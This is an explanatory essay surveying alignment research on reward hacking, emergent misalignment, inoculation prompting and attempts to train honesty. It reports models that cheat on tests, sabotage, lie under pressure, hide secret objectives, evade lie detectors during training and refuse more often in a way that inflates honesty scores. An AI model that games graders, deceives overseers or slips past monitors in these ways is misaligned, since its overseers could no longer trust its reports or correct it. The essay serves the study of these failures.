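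Other results also differ by model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a version of o3-mini that learned to cheat on unit tests during reinforcement learning. The model showed some misaligned behaviour. Its deception involving tools increased during training, while such deception decreased in a comparison model that didn't cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that after supervised training, GPT-OSS models extended cheating to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. Published results may also overstate the effect. One researcher wrote that several private attempts to cause broad misalignment by rewarding cheating had failed and that nobody had published them.

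### Asking for the cheat

The control in which users asked for insecure code resembles inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction requesting or permitting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When they included "You always speak in Spanish" in every training prompt, the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals.

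They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts for insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. When the sentence was left out at test time, these models were much less misaligned than models trained without it. But they still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, such as writing insecure code.

If the training prompt describes the cheat, the model may also learn less of the cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used supervised training on programs that passed one visible test by returning a fixed answer. When they added an instruction to the training prompt to write programs that pass only that test, the model afterwards wrote more correct programs and cheated less. With two of the four instructions they tried, it wrote more correct programs than it had before training, although every program it trained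 on was a cheat. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those programs.

Wichers and colleagues also trained a small model, Gemma 2B, only on conversations in which it agreed with users' correct solutions to arithmetic problems. The model came to agree with incorrect solutions as well. This is goal misgeneralisation in a language model, except that the training was supervised. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced the model's agreement with incorrect solutions, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

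Both studies of inoculation used supervised training, but MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation also greatly reduced broad misalignment in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues could not clearly confirm this. Their model learned to cheat with every prompt they tried, and soonest when the prompt asked it to. On two tests, however, the highest rates of misalignment occurred with inoculation prompts.

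### Meaning or mere context?

One explanation is that the effect of cheating on other tasks depends on what the model takes the cheating to mean. If the training prompt permits cheating, a cheat is no longer evidence that the Assistant is dishonest, so training should change its character less. Several controls support this. Tan and colleagues tried a prompt that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention flawed code, and it did not reduce misalignment. Neither did a meaningless string. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, unrelated instructions worked much worse than instructions that asked for the cheat.

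Tan and colleagues propose a mechanism in terms of surprise. Supervised training minimises a loss L, which depends on the probability p that the model gives to the example response. If there are only two possible responses and z is the difference between their scores, then

$$L = -\log p, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

The second expression measures how strongly training pushes the model towards the example. Suppose a model gives insecure code a probability of 0.01 after an ordinary request and 0.9 after a prompt that calls the code malicious. The prompt reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.1, so the model is under much less pressure to become malicious in general.

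In four of Wichers and colleagues' settings, prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But some of their prompts that produced no cheating before training still worked. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that inoculation prompts often failed to produce misalignment in the untrained model, perhaps because it refused harmful requests. Its adapters are small sets of added weights that carry the unwanted trait during training. They contain no information about whether anyone permits the behaviour, yet in many settings they seem to work better than prompts. Permission may therefore be only one way to account for the behaviour without changing the model's general character.

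A simpler explanation is that a model that always cheats after the same sentence in training may learn to cheat only when that sentence is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even fixed, arbitrary prompts can stop a trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. They could not determine how much of inoculation's effect this explains, and think it depends heavily on the set-up. It cannot fully explain the insecure code result, because the inoculated model still wrote insecure code without the prompt, even though its broader misalignment nearly disappeared.

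But Dubiński and colleagues found that the behaviour can depend heavily on the prompt. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this prompt, the models almost never called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When tested with it, they did so nearly 100% of the time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back in many cases, although it should have suppressed the behaviour if the models were responding only to the instruction's meaning.

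*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar problem with an invented word used to mark training contexts where misbehaviour was expected. Mentioning the word in a test prompt raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of tests, and negating the prompt often didn't prevent misbehaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues repeated the original control with GPT-4.1, training it on insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes. The legitimate reason did not remove all of the misalignment. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions had a classroom framing like the one in training. With GPT-4o, the rate under that framing was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with either kind of question.

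Mixing in harmless training data can also hide the effect from a developer who asks only ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 80% ordinary recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

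A prompt may also mean something different to a model than it does to people. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring suppressed behaviour back more strongly when they put the model in an internal state like the one it had in training. This similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning measured from the text alone. The result is a correlation in one family of models, but it could explain why an instruction and its opposite sometimes have the same effect.

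Reinforcement learning may reduce these side effects, because the model trains on its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written. When they later repeated the training prompt, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Harmless variants of the prompt no longer produced any misalignment. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in the same way.

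### Dishonest behaviour without a dishonest character

Models that oversell their work or cheat on a test often act abashed when a user points it out, then do it again. A dishonest person would be more likely to get defensive or lie again to cover it up. Based on this contrast, researchers argued in 2026 that models can look dishonest without being dishonest in the way a person is. They tested whether training models on false statements would make them dishonest more generally.

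Researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and asked it to guess each blogger's gender and argue for its guess. It guessed 284 correctly. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these correct answers and another on the same answers with the final guess reversed. They also compared copies trained on answers the model had got right or wrong on its own. They then asked the models about topics that the Chinese government censors, to see whether the models would evade the questions or repeat official positions.

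All four copies repeated official positions about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether they were trained on true or false guesses. The result was similar with another model, Gemma 3 27B. If learning to state falsehoods had made a model generally dishonest, the copies trained on false guesses should have answered these questions less honestly than the others.

A wrong guess about a blogger may be an ordinary mistake, so the researchers looked for cases closer to lying. They selected 34 persuasive arguments for the wrong gender, and a probe found the right answer in the model's internal activity in 74% of them. Training on these arguments made the model slightly more likely to repeat official positions, but no more likely to lie on a test that put it under pressure. Telling the model to play a deceiver had no consistent effect.

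This shows that false answers, even ones that conflict with information inside the model, don't always spread to other tasks. But 34 examples are very few, and a wrong guess about a blogger suggests much less malice than a hidden security hole. The researchers suspect that to become deceptive in general, a model would need a stable role, lasting private information, and repeated success at concealment, none of which were present in the experiment.

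### Trick, pursuit of reward or character?

| Experiment | Training | What spread | Best-supported lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and visible scores, 2024 | reinforcement and supervised | cheating on other tasks with approval or a score at stake | general pursuit of reward |
| Insecure code | supervised | harmful behaviour with nothing to gain | changed character, partly tied to context |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | supervised | cheating on new tasks, and wider misbehaviour in some models | pursuit of reward, with a changed character in some models |
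| Anthropic's coding tasks | reinforcement | sabotage and cooperation with malicious people | changed character |
| Reproduction with open models | reinforcement | mainly willingness to frame a colleague | a limited change of character in some runs |
| o3-mini | reinforcement | some misaligned behaviour and deception involving tools | a limited change of character |
| Coding tasks with no hints | reinforcement | cheating where tasks were familiar or scoring was obvious | a set of local tricks, with a slight pursuit of reward |
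| False guesses about bloggers | supervised | almost nothing | a local habit |

The evidence for a general pursuit of reward is the weakest, because models that cheated on new tasks usually did so when the way to a high score was obvious. The maze task was a better test, and the models mostly did not look for a way to a high score there. Changes in a model's character appear most clearly after supervised training, or after reinforcement learning in which a prompt or a set of documents had already described the cheats. Such descriptions might lead the model to connect separate cheats to a single idea of cheating, along with whatever it associated with that idea in pretraining. Experimenters could test this by running the same reinforcement learning on the same model with and without the descriptions, and training both versions until they cheat equally often.

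## Can training be changed so that honesty itself is learned?

If rewarding cheating can worsen a model's general character, rewarding good conduct might improve it. Developers could also reward a model separately for admitting what it did, describe the grader to it, or make its internal activity part of the reward. Researchers have tried all of these methods, and the resulting models often look more honest. However, a model that had learned a better proxy would also look more honest until it was given a question that the grader gets wrong.

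### Rewarding good traits directly

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on conversations designed to bring out fifteen traits. One is truthfulness, which they define as making the strongest claim the evidence supports without hiding uncertainty. Others include accepting correction and applying the same standards to everyone. A language model wrote the conversations, which cover twelve domains from medicine to creative writing, and each comes with criteria for a good response.

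These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run. A comparison model was trained with the same amount of computing power on ordinary data alone. On 53 tests not used in training, the model trained with the conversations did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 results were significantly better and three significantly worse.

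The gains depended on the reward. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests with the trait rewards, but on none of them when Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. In another run, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve without cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%, which a habit specific to medical conversations could not explain.

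A policy of satisfying graders might instead explain the result. The tests used various graders, and physicians wrote the criteria for some of the health tests, but the paper does not list the grader for each test. If language models graded both the training conversations and many of the tests, a policy that predicts which answers such graders will rate as honest would do well on both. The health-only run does not rule this out, because a grader that rewards candour in medical answers probably rewards it elsewhere too.

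Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that the tests may resemble the training data more than the difference in subject suggests. A test of deception and a conversation about truthfulness could both depend on one underlying tendency, and they hypothesize that such tendencies exist. The evidence for a single tendency is modest. Across 13 OpenAI models, scores on 33 alignment tests correlated at only 0.107 on average, though this was more than chance would produce.

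Sixteen of the 53 tests were based on data from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gain on real data makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise artificial tests. The larger gain on artificial tests could mean that it did so to some extent, or only that those tests left more room for improvement.

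The trait-trained model also refused more often, on 23.9% of the alignment tests' questions compared with 13.2%. A model that refuses to answer cannot lie, so refusals could raise an honesty score without any change in honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared only the cases where both models answered, and found an average gain of 11 points over 20 tests. But seven of those tests measure traits used in training, and they account for most of the gain. The average for the other 13 is about 6 points, and on some tests of deception there was almost no gain:

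| Test | Refusals, comparison model → trait-trained model | Gain where both answered |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | −0.3 points |
| Scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | +0.2 points |
| Deception about images and other media | 8.3% → 15.9% | +1.1 points |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% → 30.6% | +7.2 points |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% → 1.7% | +21.8 points |

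On the first three tests, any overall improvement came almost entirely from cases where at least one model refused. The coding result is better evidence that behavior changed, because refusals became rarer there.

### When a later reward points the other way

A trait learned in training also has to survive further training. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their model to give bad medical advice, its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by an average of 10 points, compared with 36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. This comparison does not show that the trait rewards caused the smaller drop, because ordinary reinforcement learning might also have made the model harder to change.

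Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a harder case, in which later rewards contradict the earlier training. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a short constitution requiring it to be honest and never to game an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded it for breaking some of those rules. The model learned to break them, even when training kept rewarding it for following the constitution on other prompts. Giving the model reasons for the rules made little difference.

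Some effects of the earlier training remained. In one of the two experiments, lying rose much less than in the model without a constitution. In the other, the model still cheated less on simple written tasks, which were unlike the coding tasks where it had learned to cheat.

The last stage of the constitution training was reinforcement learning, with a language model judging how well each answer followed the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues measured honesty with MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. On MASK's factual questions, lying fell during the earlier, supervised stages but returned almost to its original rate after reinforcement learning, even though the reward depended partly on whether the judge considered the answers honest.

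### Training a model to admit its mistakes

It may be easier to teach a model to tell the truth about what it has done than to stop it from doing wrong. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The assistant answered a question correctly in half of them and falsely in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied honestly. The training was supervised and used no reward.

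The tests were very different from this. The model worked on four long tasks, and its instructions included a second objective to be kept strictly secret. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors and secretly choose only American Airlines, although other flights were much cheaper. Afterwards, the experimenters asked whether it had a hidden objective.

Li and colleagues scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1. The original model denied every hidden objective and scored 0. Under further questioning, the trained model disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original disclosed none.

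The model had to learn to make the mistakes as well as admit them. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the false answers already supplied, it disclosed no details on any of the four tasks. They suggest that first learning to give false answers makes the model less truthful in these conversations, which leaves more for the admissions to correct.

Another experiment separated honesty from truthfulness. Li and colleagues chose difficult questions that the model had got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. They then trained it to judge its answers in one of two ways:

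| Answer the assistant has just given | Reply that matches the truth | Reply that matches the model's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The model's usual wrong answer | "No, it was false" | "Yes, it was true" |
| The correct answer | "Yes, it was true" | "No, it was false" |

The model mostly stopped disclosing its hidden objectives after training on replies that matched the truth. It disclosed much more when the training replies matched its beliefs instead, though still less than after the original training. How well the training carried over to the new tasks therefore depended more on whether the model was reporting its own beliefs than on whether the reports were true. This is the clearest sign, among the results on training for honesty, that a model can learn something like honesty as defined here.

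The same result is a problem for developers, who usually have to label admissions according to what is true rather than what the model believes. Those labels will be wrong for teaching honesty when the model is sincerely mistaken. Simple school questions mostly avoid this problem because the model knows the answers.

Li and colleagues name several limits. The model's only reason to hide its objective was an instruction in the prompt, so confessing also meant disobeying that instruction. After training, the model put such instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones 61% of the time, down from 72%, although they doubt that this change is the main explanation for its confessions. An objective acquired through training might be harder to bring out than one written in a prompt, and a model that cannot describe its objective cannot confess it. The trained model also still completed its hidden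 objectives about as often as before.

### Rewarding the confession separately

OpenAI's work on confessions, also from 2025, applies reinforcement learning to a similar idea. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report reduces the reward for the answer.

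A simple calculation shows why the separation matters. Suppose a model has earned 1 on a task by cheating, a confession that the judge accepts as honest earns another 1, and the judge catches a false denial with probability q. If admitting the cheat, or being caught denying it, cancelled the reward for the task, the choices would compare as follows:

| | Admit the cheat | Deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission cancels the task reward | 1 | 2(1 − q) |
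| Confession has a separate reward | 2 | 2 − q |

In the first row, admitting earns more reward on average than denying only if the judge catches more than half of all false denials. In the second, admitting earns more if the judge catches any, so a weak judge is enough to favour honesty, provided that it accepts true admissions.

If the judge never catches a certain kind of denial, q is zero and denial earns the same as admission, so inductive bias again decides between them. If the judge mistakes bad work for sound work and marks a true admission as false, denial earns more. The reviewer that passed the lost payment to please the engineer might have to confess to a judge that also rates the routine as correct.

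OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it. A model can also fail to confess because it hasn't recognised its mistake, which is a lack of ability rather than dishonesty. The separate reward leaves the incentive to cheat in place, so the method is more useful for finding flaws in a training environment than for making up for them.

### Describing the grader

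The methods so far try to stop a model from learning to simulate its grader. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting that the model may learn to do this and changing the grader it simulates. During training, each prompt accurately describes how the response will be graded, including any weaknesses in the grading. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better grader than any used in training. Inoculation prompting also changes the training prompt, but removes the added text after training.

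The first test used supervised learning to train an 8-billion-weight model on answers to political questions written from four partisan viewpoints, with the viewpoint named in each prompt. When the prompt later said "UNBIASED", the model answered even-handedly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same answers without the viewpoints named. The original model, which had no training on biased answers, scored 82.0%. Naming the viewpoints therefore prevented a little under half of the loss in even-handedness. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the model that judged the answers came from the same family as the one that wrote the training data.

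The second test used reinforcement learning. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was correct. The grader's suggestibility, s, set the reward for agreeing:

| User's claim | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| True, such as 3 + 4 = 7 | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| False, such as 3 + 4 = 8 | s | 1 |

In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If the values are evenly spread, a model that isn't told s earns an average reward of 1 for agreeing with a false claim, the same as for correcting it, so training gives it little incentive to correct users. A model that is told s can earn more by correcting the user when s is below 1 and agreeing when s is above 1.

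Harris and colleagues then told the model that s was zero, a value that had not appeared in training. The model agreed with 21.6% of false claims on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Random descriptions did not help, so the model was using the content of the real ones. But the method worked in only six of nine runs, and in the other three the model stayed about as sycophantic as before training. Harris and colleagues describe both experiments as small demonstrations.

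A policy that perfectly simulates the grader would pass this test, because when the prompt describes a grader who cannot be swayed, the best prediction of what that grader will accept is the correct sum. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the model has become honest. But whether it has might not matter, as long as the simulated grader knows everything the model knows.

That condition is easy to meet for one-digit addition. A description such as "an expert who finds every bug" might be enough for the lost payment, if the model can predict what that expert would say. If no person understands a fault, the model may predict only what the best human expert would say, as in Christiano and colleagues' objection to better-informed operators. Developers also have to describe their graders accurately during training, and they cannot describe weaknesses they don't know about.

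### Putting a lie detector into the reward

Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to feedback on behaviour. A lie detector that reads a model's internal activity gives a different kind of feedback. In principle, it could distinguish an honest answer from one produced by simulating the grader, even when the words are the same. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for instance, uses estimates of what a model believes about its own claims as a reward, with the aim of reducing false statements.

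The danger is that the model will learn to get past the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when this happens. Cundy and Gleave built about 65,000 examples in which a user asks a model about information it has. In one, a company's records show that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. The example includes a response that admits the incident and one that denies it.

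They fitted a detector to the internal activity of the original model, using 5% of the examples. They then simulated graders who like a lie better than the truth unless the detector flags it. A truthful response was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model cannot tell which, a lie earns on average

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

which is more than 1 only when t is below one third. By this calculation, a detector that catches half of all lies should be enough to make honesty pay.

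When models trained on their own responses with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, they gave mostly deceptive answers whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and the rate of deception rose above 85%. Yet at a catch rate of 70%, the simulated graders would have preferred the truth in about three quarters of the comparisons. The models had evidently found the kinds of lie that the detector missed, so its average accuracy on other lies was a poor guide to its accuracy on theirs.

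Three factors decided between honesty and evasion in Cundy and Gleave's experiments:

- *The detector's accuracy.* When it caught more than about 90% of lies, the trained models were mostly honest.
- *Exploration.* An algorithm that learned from a fixed set of responses, and so could not search for lies that worked, kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy.
- *The penalty for drifting from the starting model.* With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a weak one, about 90% of responses were undetected lies.

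The last factor complicates the claim that these models learned honesty. The starting model had already been trained for honesty, and the penalty kept it close to that starting point. The penalty would not protect a developer who began with a dishonest model. Undetected lies would still have earned the most reward, but the honest models had not found that policy. Cundy and Gleave point out that larger models may need fewer examples to find it, and that developers now often use weak penalties when they train models to reason. They also used only one dataset, in which a lie always contradicted something in the prompt.

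*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studied programming tasks in which models could cheat on tests but were not rewarded for deception as such. Training against a detector again produced honest models in some conditions and evasion in others. Models became honest when the penalties for setting off the detector and for drift were both strong enough. The agreement with Cundy and Gleave on drift is useful because these tasks are closer to how developers train models.

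A detector can also learn the wrong concept in its own training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines detectors fitted only to examples in which a model behaves as it should. Suppose a model is told to reply "K" if an access flag is 1 and "L" if it is 0, and the flag is 1. An obedient model replies "K", which is both the truth and the prescribed answer, so a detector of truth and a detector of prescribed answers fit the examples equally well. The truth and the prescribed answer differ when the instructions later call for a false reply. If the detector then ranks 90% of pairs correctly by prescribed answer, it ranks only 10% correctly by truth. Using it as a reward would train the model to give the prescribed answer even when that answer is false.

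Examples of lies, like those Cundy and Gleave used, help separate honesty from the rewarded proxy. But developers can collect such examples only for questions whose answers they can check, because someone has to know that the statements are lies.

### Where the grader is wrong

All these methods still rely on a person or an automated system to judge the model, and they differ in what training favours when that judgement is wrong.

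| Method | How the judgement could be wrong | What training then favours |
|---|---|---|
| Trait rewards | The grader takes a candid-sounding falsehood for honesty | Sounding candid |
| Training on admissions | The label matches the truth, but the model believes otherwise | Denying its own beliefs, with little honesty elsewhere |
| Separate confessions | The judge cannot detect the misbehaviour | Admission and denial equally |
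| Describing the grader | The description leaves out a weakness | Exploiting that weakness |
| Lie detector | The detector misses some kinds of lie | Those lies, if the model finds them |

Separate confessions have an advantage in the middle of this range, where the judge is poor but not useless, because even a small chance of detection favours admission. A lie detector, by contrast, must be very accurate, because a model that can explore will search for its weak points. Describing the grader works best against errors that developers know about but cannot feasibly remove, such as a bias towards agreement.

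Training order can also limit the damage from a poorly set reward. Bottman and Oblomkov, whose models bluffed when the reward for an unchecked verdict was too high, first trained a model on logic problems with a generous reward for honest answers that passed a check. They then cut that reward to a level slightly too low for a fresh model. The model still gave the honest verdict at least 89% of the time for another 100 steps, while models trained at the lower level from the start fell below 50% before recovering. On harder problems, three runs with a similar first stage ended at 78% to 82%, compared with 20% to 47% without it.

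A control suggests that the model in the main experiment stayed honest largely because it had become good enough at the task for honest answers to keep earning more reward than bluffs, not because honesty had become entrenched. In the control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest verdicts at random in the first stage. The model became no better at proving them, and after the cut its honesty fell to 29% before recovering.

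## How can an experiment tell honesty from apparent honesty?

An experimenter must have information that the grader lacked to tell an honest model from one that has only become better at predicting its grader. Researchers have tried to get this advantage by withholding answers from the grader, asking the model again without pressure to lie, reading its internal activity, and deliberately training models to lie.

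### Keeping the truth from the grader

The most direct method is to train with a weak grader and test with a strong one. For example, an engineer might grade the code reviewer during training, and a team of specialists with a week for each program might grade it in the test. Wen and colleagues did something similar, since they knew the right answers and their judges did not. In Christiano's grid, bilingual speakers take part only in the final test.

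Suppose the test contains 100 buggy programs and the reviewer can recognise every bug. The engineer would find 70 of the bugs, the specialists would find another 25, and nobody would find the last five.

| Bugs | Honest policy | Policy that predicts the engineer | Policy that predicts the specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 that the engineer would find | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| 25 that only the specialists would find | buggy | correct | buggy |
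| 5 that nobody would find | buggy | correct | correct |

A reviewer that reports the 25 bugs is not predicting what the engineer would say. It may still be predicting what specialists would say, because pretraining text contains plenty of expert opinion. Only the last five programs would distinguish that policy from the honest one, and nobody can check the answers for those. Better specialists would leave fewer such programs, but there would still be some. Friedl and colleagues point out that a reward cannot depend directly on facts the developers do not observe, and the same is true of a test score.

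Experimenters can check some of a model's answers by waiting. If a model predicts whether a new alloy will crack within two years, they can score the prediction when the two years are up. But waiting won't reveal the answers to many important questions, such as whether a program contains a flaw that nobody ever notices.

A bad result can also mislead, because a reviewer that calls the 25 programs correct may have missed the bugs. The experimenter needs separate evidence that the reviewer recognised them, for instance that it avoids the faulty function in its own code. A good result is little evidence of honesty if the model could not have predicted the weak grader's mistakes. This was the doubt about the small supervisors that Burns and colleagues used at OpenAI.

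### Comparing a statement with a belief

Experimenters don't need a stronger grader if they compare the model with itself. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using 1,500 situations in which a model might have a reason to say something false. Each centers on a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The test has three steps. First, the model receives a human-written prompt that pressures it to lie, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a false figure. Second, in separate conversations, the experimenters ask the model about the proposition neutrally three times, adding two related questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. If they conflict, the model counts as having no belief. Third, another language model works out what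 each response asserts, and a program compares the assertions. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, so a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest.

Of the 30 models tested in early 2025, most lied in more than a third of the situations. Grok 2 lied in 63.0%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). As a check, Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role after each answer and asked whether the answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

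Scores have since risen a great deal. By October 2026, the highest score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished situations, was 96.28%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own figures, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less honest on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more readily wrote false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked, when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) asked for them. Its written reasoning described such claims as false but low-harm.

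The honesty score is the share of situations in which the model did *not* lie, so evasive answers and missing beliefs both raise it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of situations and therefore scores 73.4%, but no model in the original study was plainly honest in more than 46% of situations. Scale Labs puts evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. If the top model were at 30%, it would have been plainly honest about 66% of the time. One of the researchers behind *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that lies of omission also count as evasion, although they can mislead a user just as well. I also wouldn't read much into small differences near the top, because when people relabelled 150 examples by hand, they disagreed with the automatic verdict on 13.6%, several times the best model's rate of lying.

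A more basic limit is how the benchmark defines a belief. Suppose the experimenters ask the code reviewer about the lost payment, once neutrally and once after a manager has said the release must go out today.

| Reviewer | Asked neutrally | Under pressure | MASK's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | buggy | buggy | honest |
| Gives way to pressure | buggy | correct | lie |
| Predicts the engineer | correct | correct | honest |

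The third reviewer passes because the policy of predicting the engineer also applies to the neutral question. MASK detects a model that tells the truth in one context but not in another. Measuring this made sense in 2025, when models did it often, but a model that has fully adopted the grader-simulating policy would get a perfect score.

More behavioural tests of the same kind might not help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how far an agent's past choices determine what it will do in a new environment. The paper assumes that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on its behaviour in the new environment. Usually several internal models fit the observed choices, and even a careful observer can predict the agent's action only if all of those models lead to the same one. Someone who has only seen the reviewer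 judge bugs that the engineer can find therefore cannot predict what the reviewer will do in the case of the lost payment.

### Reading internal states

The two reviewers who differ only on the lost payment must differ somewhere inside, so researchers have tried to read a model's belief from its activity. As a network processes text, it produces long lists of numbers at each of its layers. A linear probe multiplies each number in one such list by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability:

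$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. To fit a probe for truth, researchers run the model on many statements they have labelled true or false. Without changing the model, they then choose the weights that make p high for the true statements and low for the false ones.

This needs labels, which developers lack for exactly the questions that concern them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without. They wrote each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activity for both. They then removed the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. A probe for truth should give the two versions probabilities that add up to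 1, and it should be confident about one of them. The method therefore looks for weights that minimise

$$L = \left[p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right]^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.04. If both are 0.5, the first term is zero but the second is 0.25, so a probe can't do well by always assigning 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged the models to answer wrongly.

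Other things besides truth have this structure. For the question "Is this payment routine correct?", a probe for truth gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1, so the loss is zero. A probe for the engineer's opinion gives 1 and 0, and its loss is also zero. This is the same tie that the reward produced, but between probes of the network's internal state.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that probes for arbitrary features can achieve the minimum loss, and showed that the problem arises in practice. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the ends of prompts about film reviews, the method often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were favourable. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to find her opinion. The Alice result is more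 worrying for telling honesty from grader simulation, because the method could find a grader's opinion in the same way.

Labels do not fully solve this. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had been accurate on simple labelled statements and found that they did badly on statements containing "not", which a probe for truth should have handled easily. They also argue that a probe could have learned any property that coincides with truth in the labelled examples, such as being widely believed.

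Collin Burns, who led the 2022 proposal, was more hopeful about the ambiguity because he expected a capable model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, perhaps its own beliefs and its picture of what people believe. If so, researchers could list these features and would need only a little more evidence to choose between them. Farquhar and colleagues' results with random words count against this for the models they tested, which clearly had more than a few candidates.

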